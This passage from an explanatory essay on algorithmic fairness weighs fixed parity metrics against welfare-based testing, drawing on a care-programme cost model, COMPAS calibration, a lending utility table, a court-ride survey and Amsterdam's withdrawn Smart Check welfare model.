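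Among women aged 25 to 34, Black patients had lower costs than White patients, and the same targets raised the number of Black patients enrolled. The hypothesis that equal false negative rates help Black patients therefore holds for women in this age group but not for the hospital as a whole.

A bigger problem is that cost is a poor measure of need. At the same predicted cost, Black patients were more likely than White patients to have at least five chronic conditions, probably because they had worse access to care. Predicting health instead of cost would address this. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest going further and ranking patients by how much the programme would improve their health.

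### Checks to make before adding a constraint

Both papers propose facing the trade-offs openly, checking whether risk scores are calibrated, choosing carefully what the model predicts, and collecting suitable data. The last three matter even without a fairness constraint, because a constraint can't correct a misleading score.

A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same observed risk in every group. COMPAS, the US tool for predicting reoffending, fails this test for men and women. Of people with a score of seven, about 55% of women and 65% of men reoffended, so a judge who treats equal scores alike is stricter with women than with men of the same risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend checking calibration by regressing outcomes on scores and group membership. If the coefficient on group membership is close to zero, a given score corresponds to roughly the same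 risk in each group. Where the law allows it, including group membership in the model that produces the scores usually fixes the problem.

Calibration doesn't rule out discrimination. Suppose Black and White applicants in the same postcode default at the same rate, but Black applicants mostly live in postcodes with higher default rates. A lender that scored applicants by postcode alone could refuse nearly all Black applicants, including many who would repay, even though its scores were perfectly calibrated.

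The outcome a model predicts can also be biased. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses of diabetes underestimates the risk for every group, but most for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, who may be less likely to have been diagnosed. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues therefore counted people as diabetic if either a doctor or a blood test had identified the disease.

Designers should generally train a model on data from people like those it will be used on. If features predict outcomes differently in one group, the designer may need extra data from that group. If they predict outcomes the same way in every group, the designer can save money by collecting more data where it is cheap.

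### A testing procedure

After these checks, a designer could test a definition in eight steps:

1. List the groups affected, and state what benefits and harms their members.
2. Calculate each group's utility with no rule, and again as the tolerance ε falls to zero.
3. Reject any setting if another one is better for at least one group and worse for none.
4. Do the same for other definitions on the same data, including floors and no-harm rules.
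5. Simulate how decision-makers and applicants would respond.
6. Run a pilot, and keep a comparison group under the old rule.
7. Monitor the level each group reaches as well as the gap.
8. Revise or withdraw the rule if it meets a trigger written down in advance.

The lending example shows how the early steps work. Under group-aware demographic parity, the lender narrows the gap partly by lending to M applicants in group B. Suppose the designer doesn't know whether such a loan is worth −0.5 or +0.5 to the borrower.

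| Tolerance ε | Utility of A | Utility of B if M loans harm | Utility of B if M loans help | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 or more | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 80 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.325 | 75.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 71 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 66 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 61 |

If M loans harm borrowers, the designer should reject every tolerance below 0.20. If they help, a tolerance of 0.10 is better for B than any looser one and no worse for A, and tightening it further only hurts A. Strict parity fails in both cases, so the designer can reject it without deciding whether M loans help or harm borrowers.

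The comparison between definitions does depend on that value. Strict equal utility gives each group 0.30 and the lender 60, whether M loans harm or help. If they harm, each target is better for a different group, as before. If they help, strict parity is better for A, B and the lender.

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, explains how to estimate welfare under a new rule from records of an old one. The method uses past data to estimate how people with features x fare with a favourable decision and without one. It then weights the two estimates by the new rule's chance of a favourable decision, d(x), and averages over the population:

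Σ P(x) · [d(x) · (average welfare if approved) + (1 − d(x)) · (average welfare if refused)]

For this to work, the old rule must have approved some people with features x and refused others. In the lending example, the lender never lent to M applicants, so its records contain nothing about how such loans turn out. The lender could find out by running a pilot in which it lends to M applicants chosen at random and follows both those who got loans and those who didn't.

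The formula also assumes that one person's decision doesn't affect anyone else and that nobody changes their behaviour. The first assumption fails for school places, and the second fails when a lender cuts its spending on accuracy or workers stop training, so the procedure includes simulations. *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit* (Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria, 2025) fits a model to US admissions decisions from 2012 to 2020 and uses it to assess both policies. The effects on diversity and merit varied with how selective the college was, so the results of a test at one college may not apply to another.

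Triggers have to allow for chance. Suppose a lender receives 500 applications a year from a group, approves about 40%, and plans to review its rule if the rate falls by two percentage points. Even if nothing has really changed, random variation will set off a review about one year in four. With 5,000 applications, it will do so about one year in fifty. A lender with few applicants from a group could use a wider margin or combine several years.

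### Asking people about trade-offs

Rejecting dominated settings often leaves several options, and calculation alone isn't enough to choose among them. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest showing people the options and asking which they prefer.

One test of this approach used free rides to court. People who miss a court date in the US can end up in jail, and some miss it because they have no transport. In an invented city, 5,000 Black and 5,000 White residents have court dates, and the Black residents live further away on average, so their rides cost more. If the city spends its $10,000 budget to get as many people as possible to court, 730 more people appear, and about 30% of the rides go to Black residents. If half the rides go to Black residents, the increase falls to 710.

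The researchers showed options like these to 144 Americans chosen to match the census by sex, age and ethnicity. Only 19% chose to maximise appearances. The most popular option was demographic parity, which gave half the rides to Black residents, and the average answer was 55%. Testing a definition can therefore lead people to choose parity, as it did here even though they knew it would mean 20 fewer appearances.

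An average doesn't show how much people disagree, and it depends on who is asked. Most of these respondents had probably never needed a ride to court. A city could also survey defendants and their families, since they face the consequences of each missed appearance.

### A pilot that ended in withdrawal

Amsterdam followed much of this procedure when it built Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model used 15 data points, and an employee then checked its results. The city analysed the model for bias before the pilot and said it would decide afterwards whether this way of working was better for residents.

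According to an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, early tests found biased results and the city revised the model. When the city piloted it on live applications, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system. Testing on past data hadn't been enough to predict how the model would treat new applicants.

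The pilot led the city to end the system before adopting it permanently, though critics could see the effort as a waste of time and money. A city that had only promised in advance to meet one metric would have had less reason to stop.

### The case for a fixed rule

Fixed rules have advantages. Applicants and firms know in advance what the rule requires. A regulator can count approvals without estimating what each one is worth to the applicant. A firm can't escape a fixed target by producing a favourable study of welfare.

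A 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, would have required tools that assess defendants before trial to have equal error rates across groups. Courts could have checked compliance fairly easily, but the state would have committed to one definition of fairness without knowing whether it helped defendants in any group.

The four-fifths rule, a US guideline on employment, uses a fixed number more cautiously, to start an inquiry rather than dictate the outcome. If one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's, that counts as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer has to show a good reason for the gap. Rates of 40% and 60% would fail, since 40 is 67% of 60. The rule can still encourage levelling down, because an employer that cut the higher rate from 60% to 50% would pass without hiring anyone else.

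In *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, Foulds and Pan defend targets that equalise outcomes. They argue that equality has value in itself and that gaps in the data often come from discrimination, poverty or biased records. In those cases an accurate model would reproduce the injustice, so some loss of accuracy is intended.

They also argue that when nobody knows whether a gap is fair, an organisation should remove it if it is at least as likely to be unfair as fair and removing it doesn't reduce accuracy much. Their reason is that wrongly leaving an unfair gap in place harms the disadvantaged group, while the advantaged group can usually absorb the harm from wrongly removing a fair one.

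This argument is reasonable where closing the gap helps the disadvantaged group, but it fails in cases like the care programme, where meeting the target left Black patients with 92 fewer places. Losing those places would not remedy unfair treatment by society, however confident we were that it had happened.

The limit on lost accuracy wouldn't have prevented this either. Foulds and Pan suggest keeping performance to at least about 95% of the original model's. With equal false negative rates, the care programme still enrolled 98.5% as many high-cost patients as before, so it would have passed. Checking how many Black patients were enrolled would have revealed the problem immediately.

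Foulds and Pan defend parity only in some cases. In their 12-point checklist, they advise against it where a gap has legitimate causes, and recommend equalised odds or equal opportunity where the main harm comes from prediction errors. They want stakeholders to examine a model's behaviour beyond its fairness score, and they tell developers to keep monitoring the system and adapt it if outsiders find a flaw. This makes parity a starting assumption that evidence can overturn, much like a hypothesis.

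### When a metric becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) argue that fairness metrics are especially vulnerable to this. A gap in error rates may be a useful sign that a model serves one group badly. If the developer forces the gap to zero, the model may still serve that group badly, but there will no longer be a gap to indicate it.

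One common method of equalising error rates sets a separate cutoff for each group and makes some decisions at random. If a model is less accurate for one group, this method can only add mistakes for the other. Weerts and colleagues point out that this might help the disadvantaged group when people compete for a limited number of interviews, but not when doctors are trying to detect a disease.

The same gap can also have different causes, and demographic parity doesn't address all of them. Suppose managers' biased appraisals lower every score in one group by about the same amount. Demographic parity corrects the bias by lowering the cutoff for that group. Now suppose a disease is harder to detect in one group because fewer patients have symptoms. Demographic parity would close the gap in treatment rates by requiring doctors to treat more people in that group without knowing which of them are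 ill, even though the treatment has severe side effects.

Firms can also meet a fixed target in bad faith. An employer could hire carefully from one group and at random from another, then cite the second group's poor results as a reason to discriminate against it later. Foulds and Pan reply that most people who use parity will act in good faith. If so, the case for a fixed rule is weaker, because people acting in good faith have less need for a rule that is hard to game. A platform can also game Meta's compliance metric by showing an ad to fewer people in every group.

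Goodhart's law also applies to utility estimates. A lender that has to show a certain level of borrower welfare could choose optimistic assumptions about what a loan is worth. Using several measures makes this harder, especially if some aren't used to set the lending rule. For example, a lender could set its rule using repayment data while an auditor surveys borrowers about their finances.

### Disagreement about utility

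Kasy favours judging algorithms by their effects on welfare, but acknowledges that people may disagree about whose welfare counts, how to measure it (by rights, resources, opportunities or results), and how much extra weight to give those who are worse off.

Fixed metrics don't avoid these disputes, because they have answers built in. Demographic parity measures welfare correctly only if every approval is worth the same. Kasy argues that most other definitions reflect the decision-maker's interests. In his example, a company promotes the employees who an algorithm predicts will add most to profits. The company passes over two Black employees because the algorithm predicts that one will have children and the other will care for elderly relatives. An economist finds no bias, since the algorithm maximises profit as intended, but the two employees lose the income and status of a promotion.

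A designer can handle some of the disagreement by repeating the test with every utility value that people seriously propose, as with the M loans. If the answer changes with the assumed value, the designer has to gather evidence about that value or ask people to choose.

### Setting the rules for revision in advance

The most serious objection to revising a definition is that an organisation can keep changing it until its system looks good. A hospital that wanted to defend equal false negative rates could report results only for women aged 25 to 34.

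The organisation can guard against this by publishing its choices before it sees any results. These should include the groups, the measure of benefit, the baseline, the triggers, and who decides what happens when a trigger is met. The organisation should also report every definition it tried. Applicants would then know which rule applies to them and what could change it, which restores much of the predictability of a fixed rule.

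Triggers set in advance only catch problems that somebody foresaw. A hospital that measured need by cost could have monitored costs for years without discovering that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same predicted costs. Researchers found this by comparing predicted costs with other health records. An organisation therefore needs a way to change its measures for reasons it didn't anticipate, and it should publish those reasons.

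Outside auditors can find such problems and make self-serving revisions harder if they have enough access. After a public records request, Amsterdam gave reporters several versions of Smart Check and data on how it had evaluated real applicants. Meta's official reviewer, by contrast, saw only totals that the company supplied.

Machine learning engineers often choose a fairness method as if it were a technical detail, although the choice determines who gets benefits and who bears burdens. Weerts and colleagues doubt that engineers have the moral authority to make this choice alone, and they ask for openness about the moral reasoning behind a design. Their objection also applies to fixed definitions, since somebody has to choose them.

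If a firm won't share its data and the regulator can't force it to, the regulator can't check utilities or triggers. A fixed rule based on something the regulator can count may then be the best option. A minimum rate for each group would usually be safer than equal rates, provided there is some evidence that the rule benefits the people it adds.
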